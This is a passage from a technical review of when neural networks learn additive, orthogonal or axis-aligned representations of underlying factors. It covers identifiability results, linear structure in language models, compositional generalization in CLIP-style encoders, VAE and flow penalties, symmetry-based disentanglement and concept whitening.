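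The tasks must be varied enough that, for every factor, the tasks that do not use it together use all the others. With three factors, this condition fails if some tasks use the first two together and the rest use only the third. No task then uses one of the first two factors without the other, and Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that such factors would stay mixed. The theorem also assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary freely within each set of relevant factors, but it does not require the factors to be independent.

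A practical version of the method replaced the strict limit with a lasso penalty on the predictors' weights. In tests on 3D Shapes, with labels that were noisy weighted sums of a few factors, it achieved a high MCC at suitable penalty strengths, even when the factors were strongly correlated. Training without the penalty and then applying linear ICA did much worse with correlated factors, because ICA assumes the factors are independent. But the right penalty strength is hard to find without knowing the factors, since error on new data does not distinguish a mixed representation from an unmixed one.

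### What next-token prediction determines

Language models usually compute next-token probabilities with the same formula. The input x is the preceding text, and each label y is a token (a word or part of a word). Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use this formula in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* to explain why g(king) − g(queen) is nearly parallel to g(man) − g(woman).

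In their model of language, each token corresponds to one combination of binary factors, and a context fixes some factors and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)), where f(x) is the context's vector and g gives each token's vector. Suppose these log-odds equal those of "man" against "woman" in every context that leaves gender open, as they do when the factors are independent. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with every such f(x), so they are identical within the space that these context vectors span.

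Earlier theories of word embeddings use similar reasoning about co-occurrence. They often measure it by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words appear together and how often they would by chance. These theories also require probability ratios to match, which can fail in real text, for instance if the odds of a male word rather than a female one vary with the profession under discussion.

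Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second explanation that does not need matching odds. It concerns contexts that do fix the gender. The correct probability of a token with the wrong gender is then zero, and the network can approach zero only by making dot products ever larger. If v is the gender step for one pair of tokens, and f₁ and f₀ are the context vectors for the two genders, the relevant part of the loss is

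exp(−v·f₁) + exp(v·f₀).

If the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent makes v grow without limit, and its direction converges to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differs only in gender has the same f₁ and f₀, so all the gender steps become parallel. The proof covers only this part of the training problem.

In simulations of the whole model with three to seven factors, the average cosine between steps for the same factor was at least 0.97, even though the factors had randomly generated dependencies. In Meta's open language model LLaMA-2, steps for the same word relation were more aligned than steps for different relations, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

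In later work on training dynamics, Yang and colleagues found that interactions between factors can keep parallelism below 1, which is a reason to expect imperfect alignment. The theorem by Jiang and colleagues identifies a pressure towards parallel directions, but it does not show that this pressure outweighs all the others in a full language model.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, ask which linear patterns must appear in every model with the same next-token probabilities. They extend Roeder and colleagues' result to models of different widths and drop the diversity condition. Only part of f(x) affects its dot products with differences between token vectors. Two models have identical probabilities exactly when compatible linear maps relate this part of f(x) in one model to that in the other, and likewise for the corresponding parts of their token vectors.

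Suppose a text s, with representation f(s), is followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" A model represents this question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer, its representation of the text with the question is a linear function of f(s) plus a constant. A linear probe on f(s) can then reproduce the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no". If the directions involved all lie in the part of the representation that affects the output, either every model with the same output probabilities has this property or none does.

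Parallel token differences are less certain to be preserved, because only the part that affects the output has to stay parallel. Two differences are parallel in that part when, for example, the log-odds of "easy" against "easiest" are a fixed multiple of those of "lucky" against "luckiest" in every context. Marconato and colleagues suggest that such symmetries in a model's probabilities reflect regularities in human writing.

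### What a linear map leaves open

If f(x) = Az + b, where z is the vector of factors, the representation is additive, but the factor directions (the columns of A) can be at any angle to one another. They also need not align with the coordinate axes, since A can mix every factor into every coordinate.

Stronger assumptions can determine the angles between factor directions. Reizinger and colleagues prove that if every image has its own label and training fixes the length of each label vector at 1, the representation equals z up to rotation, reflection and a common scale. The factor directions are then perpendicular, but the axes remain unknown. Vafidis and colleagues also obtain perpendicular directions, but from noisy observations and many tasks with randomly oriented boundaries.

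| Setting | Additive | Orthogonal | Axis-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled data, independent factors | no | no | no |
| Classifier with clustered factors | yes | no | no |
| One label per image, label vectors of length 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Informative auxiliary variable | yes | yes | yes |
| Sufficiently varied sparse tasks | yes | yes | yes |

"No" means that the assumptions do not guarantee the property, although a particular network may still have it.

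### Where the assumptions are likely to fail

The classifier theorem assumes that different factor values always produce different inputs. This fails for photographs in which one object hides another, because the image no longer determines the hidden object's position. Jiang and colleagues need a similar assumption, that each token reveals the value of every factor, and they acknowledge that it may not hold for real language models. An ambiguous word such as "bank" is a counterexample. The theorem on sparse tasks assumes less. Inputs may contain information unrelated to the factors, but they must still determine the factors that predict the labels.

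Some common networks do not meet the label diversity condition. The 1,000 classes in the standard version of ImageNet are enough for the vision transformer that Reizinger and colleagues tested, which has 768 activations in its last hidden layer, but not for ResNet-50, which has 2,048. The differences between 1,000 label vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so at least 1,049 independent directions in ResNet-50's last hidden layer have no effect on the relative probabilities of the classes, and the classification loss does not determine the activity along them. Language models have far more tokens in their vocabularies than activations in their last hidden layer, but their token vectors may still fail to span the whole space.

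All these guarantees also apply only to perfect optima. Marconato and colleagues point out that a language model of this form cannot match the true distribution exactly, because it assigns every sequence a probability above zero and some sequences never occur in real text. Training on many tasks may reduce the error caused by imperfect training. Vafidis and colleagues show that if the errors on different tasks are independent and average zero, the error in the recovered factors shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

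The limit on the number of factors may be the most restrictive assumption for large models. The theorem by Reizinger and colleagues assumes that the representation has as many dimensions as there are factors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that real networks probably have far fewer dimensions than the world has factors. The paper still reports some evidence of additivity. In a vision transformer, the activations for a picture of an elephant plus those for a picture of a pink ball approximate the activations for a picture of both. Across ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline when using activations (p < 0.00001) but not when using pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

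Additivity alone does not make the factors recoverable when they outnumber the dimensions. Suppose three objects each add a vector of length 1 to a two-dimensional representation, at angles of 120° to one another. The three vectors sum to zero, so a scene with all three objects has the same representation as an empty one. If a scene can contain at most one object, the four possible scenes have different representations. Klindt and colleagues therefore propose sparse coding, which looks for the fewest active factors that explain each activation vector. Under suitable conditions, sparse coding can also fix the axes.

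## Whether recognising new combinations requires orthogonal directions

No training set contains every combination of object, colour and position. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations, and even everyday ones can be missing. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, cite "tiny seat" and "melted apple", which rarely or never occur in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. A model trained on such data has to recognise the missing combinations from their parts, an ability called compositional generalization.

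Uselis and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a model that can recognise new combinations of factors must have an additive representation in which different factors have orthogonal directions.

### Three requirements

Suppose there are k factors with n values each. An encoder f with fixed weights turns the input x_c, which has the factor values c = (c₁, …, c_k), into a vector. A linear readout h_T, trained on a subset T of the combinations, gives each value j of factor i a score h_T(z)_ij and predicts the value with the highest score. The readout can be a linear probe. In CLIP, it can also consist of the vectors that the text encoder computes for captions such as "a photo of a cat". Uselis and colleagues require three things:

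- Divisibility: the readout has room for every combination. For every c, some vector z has its highest score for each factor i at the value c_i.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any permitted subset classifies all combinations correctly. For every permitted T, every c and every i, h_T(f(x_c))_ij is highest at j = c_i.
- Stability: readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities. For all permitted T and T′, every input x and every i and j, p_T(j | f(x)) = p_T′(j | f(x)), where p_T(j | z) = exp(h_T(z)_ij) / Σ_m exp(h_T(z)_im).

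Transferability already implies divisibility, which is a separate item because it sets a minimum on the number of dimensions.

The theorem covers k factors with two values each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss. The permitted subsets are either all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all those containing only an anchor combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, each subset has 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first case and 11 in the second.

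### From maximum margins to right angles

When a linear boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss converges in direction to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points. The proof scales the weights so that these nearest points score +1 and −1.

With two factors, every permitted subset leaves out one of the four coloured shapes. If the blue circle is left out, the red circle is the only circle in the subset. The only example of a class always lies on the margin, so the red circle's shape score is exactly −1. Each of the four inputs is the only one of its shape in some subset. By stability, the shape classifier is the same for all subsets, so both triangles score +1 and both circles score −1. Likewise, both red inputs have a colour score of +1 and both blue inputs have a colour score of −1.

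The weights of a maximum-margin classifier are parallel to the shortest segment between the two classes. Without the blue circle, this segment runs from the red circle to some point p = (1 − λ)·(red triangle) + λ·(blue triangle). Without the blue triangle, it runs from some point q = (1 − γ)·(red circle) + γ·(blue circle) to the red triangle. Since the classifier is the same, both segments are the same step v:

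v = p − (red circle) = (red triangle) − q.

Along the segment to p, the colour score changes by −2λ, from 1 to 1 − 2λ. Along the segment from q, it changes by 2γ, from 1 − 2γ to 1. These changes must be equal and neither λ nor γ can be negative, so λ and γ are both 0. The step v therefore leads from the red circle to the red triangle. The same argument for blue inputs shows that v also leads from the blue circle to the blue triangle, so the representation is additive.

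Because v leaves the colour score unchanged, it is perpendicular to the colour weights. By the same reasoning as for shape, those weights are parallel to the step from blue to red, so v is orthogonal to that step.

The converse also holds for binary factors. If the representation is additive with orthogonal directions, any permitted subset produces the same, correct classifiers. By Pythagoras' theorem, changing other factors as well can only lengthen the segment between a factor's two classes, so the shortest segment joins points that differ only in that factor. Every permitted subset contains such a pair of inputs for each factor.

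### Which assumption produces the right angles

Transferability alone does not require orthogonality. Suppose the four activations form a slightly slanted square, (s + 0.25c, c), so that the shape and colour directions are 76° apart. A maximum-margin shape classifier has weights (1, −0.25) and no constant when trained without the blue circle, and weights (1, 0) and a constant of 0.25 when trained without the red circle. Both versions classify all four inputs correctly, as do the classifiers for the other subsets and for colour.

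Only stability fails. The two shape classifiers give the red circle scores of −1 and −0.5, or probabilities of 27% and 38% that it is a triangle. If the slant a increases from 0.25, transfer keeps working until a reaches 0.5, where the angle is about 63°. The 45° parallelogram is past that point, so a readout trained on some of its inputs can fail on the rest.

The proof therefore gets orthogonality from the assumption that the readouts agree exactly. If they agree only approximately, the directions in this example are still nearly orthogonal, because the two scores differ by 2a and a small difference implies a small slant. But this comparison depends on the scaling in the proof. Real gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, so the probabilities of correctly classified inputs all tend to 0 or 1. In that limit, any two readouts that classify everything correctly give the same probabilities,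 whatever the angle between the directions.

Whether orthogonality is required also depends on the learning rule. In an additive representation, the red triangle minus the blue triangle plus the blue circle gives the red circle. A learner that used this sum could fill in the missing vector and then train on all four, even with the 45° parallelogram. Uselis and colleagues show that, for k factors with n values each, 1 + k(n − 1) suitably chosen inputs determine every vector of an additive representation, whether or not its directions are orthogonal. For three factors with ten values each, that is 28 of 1,000 combinations. Their theorem gives the conditions that standard training needs to be stable, which are stricter than those needed to recognise new combinations.

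The other premises limit where the theorem applies:

- The encoder is fixed, and only the readout changes with the subset. In practice, training without red circles would also affect where the encoder places them. When CLIP uses caption vectors as its readout, nobody retrains that readout, so stability concerns classifiers that no one builds.
- The factors are binary. Uselis and colleagues extend the prediction to factors with more values without a proof. In simulations that optimised embeddings and readouts together, additive R² was at least 0.7 in most settings, and cosines between factors fell as the number of factors grew.
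- The readout is linear. A powerful nonlinear readout could memorise every combination from any encoder that gives different inputs different vectors. In a network that ends in several nonlinear layers, the theorem describes only the input to the final linear layer.

### How many dimensions are needed

Divisibility alone requires at least as many dimensions as factors, d ≥ k. To see why, pick two values of each factor. The readout must separate them with a flat boundary, and the k boundaries must create a region for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. In d dimensions, k boundaries create at most

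C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

regions, where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from k. This is less than 2ᵏ whenever d is less than k. Three lines, for example, divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary factors have eight combinations.

The bound does not depend on n, the number of values per factor. If each of the k factors has its own axis, with its values evenly spaced along it, k dimensions are enough for any n. The minimum rises to 1 + k(n − 1) if each probe must give one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. For ten factors with 100 values each, the minimum is 10 dimensions without this requirement and 991 with it.

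How close training comes to the minimum depends on the loss. In simulations by Uselis and colleagues, softmax cross-entropy, the type of loss used for CLIP, reached 99% accuracy with about k dimensions. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question and resembles the loss of the image-and-text model SigLIP, often needed about 2k. Scaling all vectors to length 1 raised the number of dimensions needed by roughly one.

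The bound assumes that every combination can occur, so it does not rule out superposition when only a few factors are active at a time.

### Additive structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, found that CLIP's text embedding of an adjective-noun caption is approximately the sum of a vector for the adjective and a vector for the noun. They computed each word's vector by averaging the embeddings of captions that contain the word. On MIT-States, a dataset of objects in different states, these sums let them replace 28,175 caption vectors with 360 word vectors. Accuracy at naming both the state and the object rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%.

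In such a model, the logarithm of the joint probability of a caption and an image is the dot product of their vectors plus a constant, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image vectors span the whole space, the caption vectors are additive exactly when the factors are independent given any image under the model's probabilities. Some phrases violate this independence. When the team gave an image generator the caption "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green". When given the sum of the averaged vectors for "green" and "house", the generator drew houses that were green in colour. The study did not test whether the directions were orthogonal.

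Uselis and colleagues examined image embeddings instead, from 28 encoders in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They used dSprites with added colours, MPI3D, and PUG-Animal, a set of rendered animals in 64 settings. To compute additive R², they trained linear probes for every factor, projected the embeddings onto the probes' directions and whitened the result. They measured the cosines on the original embeddings and averaged their absolute values.

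| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Encoder with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive R² after projection and whitening | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Cosine between values of the same factor | 0.53 to 0.55 | – |
| Cosine between different factors | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

Every pretrained encoder had a higher R² than the random one on the same dataset, but all of these values were well below 1. The unexplained variance was spread over many directions, none of them dominant.

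The cosines are harder to interpret because they depend on how many dimensions the encoder's activity occupies. Random directions in D dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about √(2/(πD)), which is 0.1 for 64 dimensions and 0.33 for six. An encoder whose activity occupies more dimensions will therefore have lower cosines between factors even if training did nothing to separate them. The higher cosines within a factor show that its values tend to lie along a few shared directions, which is easiest to see for ordered factors such as size and position. The gap between cosines within and between factors was much smaller on ImageNet-AO, a dataset of unusual adjective–noun pairs, where one CLIP model had average cosines of 0.10 between nouns, 0.14 between adjectives and 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

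#### Why reverse predictivity gives lower scores

The R² of 0.4 to 0.6 is much higher than the reverse R² of 0.09 that Kutluozen and colleagues measured for DINOv3 on dSprites, mainly because Uselis and colleagues discard all variance outside the probes' directions before computing the score. Their version of dSprites has 49 factor values, so the probes span at most 49 of the 768 dimensions in a typical encoder. In the earlier example of two factors alongside 98 unrelated coordinates, reverse R² is 2%, but additive R² would be 100% after projection onto ideal probe directions.

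Additive R² also penalises factors encoded along a curve less, because it fits a separate vector to each value. The projected score measures how the information available to a probe is organised, while reverse R² measures how much of the whole representation the factors explain.

#### Additivity and accuracy on unseen combinations

Encoders with higher projected R² also classified unseen combinations more accurately. Uselis and colleagues found this trend on all three datasets and with probes trained on 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although the trend flattened where accuracy was close to its maximum. It also appeared when CLIP-like models used caption vectors instead of trained probes.

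This is a correlation across models that differ in size, data and training method. A better encoder may score higher on both measures because its probes find cleaner directions. The comparison also uses accuracy on unseen combinations rather than the drop in accuracy from seen to unseen ones, so an encoder that represents a factor poorly everywhere does badly on both measures. Comparing encoders with equal accuracy on seen combinations would be a stronger test.

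### Decodability comes before additivity

In a 2025 study, Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on pairs of factors, such as shape and colour, and varied both the number of values per factor and the number of combinations in which each value appeared. With three values per factor and two combinations per value, accuracy was close to 100% on seen combinations but much lower on unseen ones. For handwritten digits in different colours, digit recognition fell by about 78%. These results are optimistic because the team used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

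More images of the same combinations helped little. With only one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations after a fourfold increase in the number of images. More varied combinations helped far more, and the representation changed along with accuracy:

| Share of combinations in training | Linear probe trained on all combinations | Additive structure | Network's accuracy on unseen combinations |
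|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | below 80% | little | chance |
| 25 to 75% | about 100% | emerging | 60 to 80% |
| 75 to 100% | about 100% | R² above 0.8 | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle range, a linear probe can decode both factors from the representation, yet the network misclassifies many new combinations. The probe succeeds because it was trained on those combinations, whereas the network's output layer was not. Without additive structure, the combinations used to train the network do not determine where the decision boundary should lie for new ones.

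The link between additivity and accuracy partly follows from how additivity was measured. Uselis and colleagues computed additive R² on all combinations, including unseen ones, so a high score means that the encoder places new combinations close to the sum of their parts.

They also prove that a linear classifier trained on two combinations per value can recognise all the rest if the representation is additive and the factor vectors are as linearly independent as additivity allows. With 24 values per factor, 48 of the 576 combinations are enough, provided that shared values connect them all in one chain. The proof does not require orthogonal directions.

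When the team applied this result to pretrained models, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one factor on every dataset, but no model generalised perfectly. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on properties such as shape, size and orientation.

### Disentangled models that fail on new combinations

Earlier work had tested the idea by training models to be disentangled and then checking whether they generalised. The first results were encouraging. In *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018), a variational autoencoder trained without certain digits, such as thick sevens or narrow zeros, could still reconstruct them. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on 3D Shapes with strongly correlated factors. The models encoded unseen combinations in sensible positions and produced the right images from them.

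More systematic tests gave worse results. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, varied both the degree of disentanglement and the difficulty of the new combinations. They concluded that disentanglement was not sufficient for the harder forms of generalisation, even when they supplied perfectly disentangled factor values directly. However, that result concerns producing images, and a decoder can fail to draw a new combination even when the combination's representation is perfectly additive and a linear readout could still recognise the factors.

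In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested recognition in more than 2,000 models. They trained these using 17 approaches, including disentanglement methods, ordinary supervised networks and networks pretrained on ImageNet. In one test, a model trained on small hearts and large squares might have to predict the factors, such as shape and size, of large hearts and small squares. Other tests used factor values between or beyond those in the training data. All the models struggled. When one factor was outside its training range, they tended to predict a value inside that range, but they still predicted the other factors fairly accurately.

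These failures are consistent with the theorem by Uselis and colleagues, which requires additivity across all combinations. A disentanglement score computed on seen combinations does not measure where the encoder places new ones. Schott and colleagues similarly note that identifiability guarantees hold only for the training distribution. Additivity also does not determine the vector of a value that never occurred in training, so tests beyond the training range pose a different problem.

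In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues asked whether models fail on new combinations because the encoder puts them in the wrong place or because the decoder cannot draw them. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), this work showed that highly disentangled models still fail when factors interact, meaning that the effect of one factor on the image depends on another. Rotation, for example, changes different pixels for a heart than for a square.

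*Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024), a later reply, attributes part of the problem to models that do not divide an image into objects. It tested Slot Attention, a network that assigns a separate vector to each object. The tests left out half of the colours for one shape in 3D Shapes and half of the rotations of the heart in dSprites, and the model could reconstruct the missing combinations. With a new training dataset, it could also reconstruct new shapes. This success does not show that the factor directions were additive or orthogonal, because separating objects differs from separating the factors of a single object.

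## Training methods that build disentangled directions in

Training can favour disentangled representations by adding a penalty on the representation to the loss, using data with known transformations or labelled concepts, or restricting where nonlinearity occurs in the architecture. These methods require different amounts of prior knowledge about the factors.

### Penalties in variational autoencoders

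For each image x, the encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for every coordinate j of a short code. The network draws each coordinate from a normal distribution with these values, and the decoder reconstructs an image x̂ from the result. With squared error, training minimises

E‖x − x̂‖² + β · ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − log σ_j² − 1).

The sum, with its factor of ½, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the code for this image and a standard normal distribution. β is 1 in an ordinary VAE and usually larger in a β-VAE.

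A coordinate with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss and carries no information. A coordinate with σ_j = 0.1, whose squared means average 0.99, adds 2.3β. Using it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. A large β therefore causes the network to stop using coordinates and lose detail. Shi counteracts this by rewarding the entropy of each coordinate, which is higher when its values vary more. The best setting lowered the reconstruction error by 38%. The reward also helps explain why shape and size tended to merge in Shi's experiments, since a coordinate that encodes both has more entropy than one that encodes either alone.

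FactorVAE and β-TCVAE put extra weight on only the total correlation part of the KL term. Total correlation is the divergence between the distribution of codes over the whole dataset and the distribution they would have if all coordinates were independent. Penalising it discourages dependence between coordinates without directly penalising the information they carry about the image. But the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues shows that independence does not determine the axes.

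### Why VAEs favour principal directions

VAEs nevertheless align their coordinates with the factors more often than this argument suggests. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) attributes this to a simplification in the encoder, which adds noise to each coordinate independently. If the noise could be correlated across coordinates, rotating the code and undoing the rotation in the decoder would leave the loss unchanged.

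Let J_j be the change in the decoder's output per unit change in coordinate j, with one entry per pixel. Small noise in the code then adds an expected error of Σ_j ‖J_j‖²σ_j². For the coordinates that the network uses, σ_j is small, and the KL term depends on the noise almost entirely through Σ_j log σ_j². Rolínek and colleagues hold this sum fixed, like a budget of precision that the coordinates share. The error is lowest when coordinates with larger effects on the image get less noise. For two coordinates, the minimum is

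2‖J₁‖‖J₂‖σ₁σ₂.

Rotating the code changes the lengths of J₁ and J₂ but not the area of the parallelogram between them. The product of the lengths is at least this area, and equals it only when J₁ and J₂ are perpendicular. The error is therefore lowest when different coordinates change the image in perpendicular ways. With a linear decoder, the axes are the principal components of the data. With a nonlinear decoder, the same holds locally around each image.

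Rolínek and colleagues illustrate this with a decoder that turns (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The squared lengths of its two columns are 50 and 3, so the minimum error is 24.5σ₁σ₂. Rotating the code by 45° raises this to 52.4σ₁σ₂. The original axes are not quite optimal, because the columns have a dot product of −4. Rotating the code by about 5° from those axes makes the columns perpendicular and lowers the error to 23.2σ₁σ₂. If x and y were the true factors, minimizing the error would move the code slightly away from them.

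The method also fails when two factors have perpendicular effects of equal strength. The columns then stay perpendicular under any rotation of the factors' coordinates, so the noise does not favour the true factors over rotated ones. For example, this happens with small horizontal and vertical movements of a round spot.

Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by training a β-VAE whose noise could be correlated across coordinates. The table shows the results on dSprites. The disentanglement score is a version of MIG, and the distance to orthogonality is 0 when the columns are perpendicular.

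| Model | Disentanglement score | Distance to orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.21 | 1.08 |
| β-VAE with correlated noise | 0.12 | 1.73 |
| Autoencoder without noise | 0.09 | 1.62 |
| Random decoder | – | 1.86 |

Allowing correlated noise removed most of the β-VAE's advantage, as the theory predicts. The theorem covers only the noise term, with the rest of the loss held fixed, so it shows a pressure toward perpendicular columns during training but does not guarantee them in the final model. Even the β-VAE's columns were far from perpendicular on dSprites, but on simulated data from a linear map, the distance from perpendicular was 0.00 and the disentanglement score was 0.99.

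### Entropy-ordered flows

Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, turn this accidental preference into an explicit penalty. They use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns each image into a code with as many coordinates as the image has numbers. Training by maximum likelihood makes the codes approximately follow a standard normal distribution, which again leaves the axes undetermined. Galperin and Köthe add λ times the penalty

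L_H = Σ_i log‖J_i‖ − log|J|,

where |J| is the volume spanned by all the columns. The penalty is 0 exactly when the columns are perpendicular. For the decoder in the previous example, it is 0.06 with the original axes and 0.82 after the 45° rotation. Computing every column would be too slow for large images, so each training step uses one random column per image. A step takes 2.5 times as long as it does without the penalty.

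After training, the method ranks the coordinates by entropy, which rises with the average of log‖J_i‖. Coordinates that change the image strongly come first and those that encode only noise come last, much as PCA ranks components by variance. With a linear decoder, the method reduces to PCA.

Galperin and Köthe trained flows with different random seeds on CelebA portraits reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. They called a coordinate stable if the average squared cosine between its effect on the image and that of its counterpart in another run was at least 0.5. With the penalty at λ = 1, about 121 of 2,352 coordinates were stable after 300 passes through the data, and 154 after 500. A flow without the penalty had no stable coordinates. In the best VAE, 16 of 32 coordinates were stable.

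Some stable coordinates had recognisable and very local effects, such as changing the direction of the eyes. The same features appeared when the pixels of all images were shuffled in the same way, so the network did not need built-in information about which pixels were neighbours.

Stability does not show that the coordinates match the factors, however. PCA had 653 stable components by the same measure. On datasets with known factors, the flows were sometimes better than VAEs and sometimes worse:

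| Model | Stable coordinates, CelebA | MIG, dSprites | DCI, dSprites | MIG, 3D Shapes | DCI, 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow, λ = 1 | 121 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Flow, λ = 0.1 | 25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| FactorVAE | 16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| β-TCVAE | 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| β-VAE | 10 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The stronger penalty gave the most stable coordinates but scored lower on dSprites than the weaker one. Galperin and Köthe also expect difficulties with data that form separate clusters, such as images of different digits, because a flow has to distort its coordinates severely to fit the gaps between clusters, but the penalty keeps the coordinates smooth.

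### Known transformations

Another approach starts with the ways in which a scene can change. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, consider transformations that form a group, which means that one can combine and undo them. Suppose the group splits into independent parts, such as rotations and colour changes. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if its space divides into matching subspaces and each part of the group changes only its own subspace. In the linear version of the definition, every transformation g also acts as a matrix ρ(g):

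f(g·w) = ρ(g) f(w),

where w is the state of the scene and f(w) is its representation.

Representing an object's rotation in the image plane by a linear map takes at least two coordinates. A linear map on one coordinate can only multiply it by a real number r. If turning the object by 1° multiplies the coordinate by r, then 360 such turns must restore the original value, so r³⁶⁰ = 1 and r is 1 or −1. The coordinate can then take at most two values, which is too few for 360 angles. Two coordinates are enough if the angle θ is represented as (cos θ, sin θ), because turning the object by α then multiplies this vector by the matrix with rows (cos α, −sin α) and (sin α, cos α).

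If a representation encodes an object's rotation as a point on the unit circle and its colour as a separate coordinate, it is additive, but rotation has no single direction. Turning the object from 0° to 90° adds (−1, 1) to the circle coordinates, while turning it from 90° to 180° adds (−1, −1), which is perpendicular to the first step. No fixed vector turns the object by 90° from every starting angle, but a fixed matrix does, whatever the colour.

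Linearity alone does not separate the factors, as the tetrahedron with coordinates (s, c, sc) shows. Changing the shape reverses the signs of the first and third coordinates, and changing the colour reverses the signs of the second and third. Both changes are linear, but the definition of disentanglement rules out this representation because both affect the third coordinate.

The definition also rules out some separations that seem natural, such as giving rotation about each of the three spatial axes its own subspace. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order, so these rotations are not independent parts of the group and must share a subspace. A representation can store the object's rotation as the directions of two perpendicular arrows attached to it. This takes six numbers, and every rotation acts on them linearly.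 Colour can still have a separate subspace.

Higgins and colleagues also trained a VAE on a small world in which an object moved horizontally, moved vertically and changed colour. Each factor wrapped around, so an object that moved off the right edge reappeared on the left. The VAE gave each factor approximately one coordinate but did not preserve the wrapping. Changing a factor by one step added constants to the coordinates instead of multiplying them by a matrix. A linear representation would need a plane for each factor, or six coordinates in total.

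Training a network so that transformations act linearly on its representation requires examples of inputs before and after a transformation. In the usual method, as summarised in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* (Berman, Hallak and Shocher, 2025), a network learns an encoder e and a matrix ρ(g) for each transformation g such that e(g·x) ≈ ρ(g)e(x), often with a decoder that reconstructs the input. Requiring reconstruction rules out an encoder that maps every input to zero, which would satisfy the equation perfectly.

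This method depends on knowing how to split the group. Higgins and colleagues note that some groups can also split into parts that mix position with colour, and the definition does not say which split is useful. They suggest that an agent could find the natural split by acting on the world. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) argues that such interaction is necessary and still images are not enough. *Disentangling by Subspace Diffusion* (2020) reported that no general unsupervised algorithm yet existed for splitting groups such as 3D rotations, where the order of operations matters.

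### Labelled concepts

If examples of each concept are available, training can assign concepts to chosen axes directly. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replace a batch normalization layer, which rescales each channel of an image network to mean 0 and variance 1. Their new layer computes

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ),

where μ is the mean activation, W is a whitening matrix and Q is a rotation. The rotation does not undo the whitening, because uncorrelated channels with equal variance stay uncorrelated after any rotation. Training chooses Q to maximise

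Σ_j (average of z′_j over the examples of concept j),

so that images of concept j have high activations on axis j. The examples can come from a separate dataset. Training alternates between the two goals. It updates the rest of the network on the classification task with Q fixed, and every 20 batches it updates Q on the concept examples with everything else fixed.

Chen and colleagues added this layer to networks that had already learned to recognise scenes in photographs from the Places365 dataset, then trained them for one more pass through the data. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet-18 and rising from 54.7% to 54.9% in ResNet-50. The average cosine between activation vectors for different concepts fell from 0.74 to 0.05. When they instead trained a standard network to classify the concepts from its first few coordinates, the cosine stayed at about 0.74, so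 classifying the concepts well did not make their activation vectors orthogonal.

The lower cosine is weak evidence that the labels helped. The labels directly affect only the rotation Q, and a rotation preserves the cosines between vectors, so most of the drop must come from centring, whitening and the retraining that accompanied them. A better test of the labels is how well a single axis identifies its concept. Concept whitening generally did better on this test than directions fitted to ordinary networks after training.

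Chen and colleagues also shuffled the activations on one axis across images and measured how much the loss increased. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made airfields harder to recognise but had little effect on bedrooms. Unlike decoding accuracy, this is evidence that the network used the axis.

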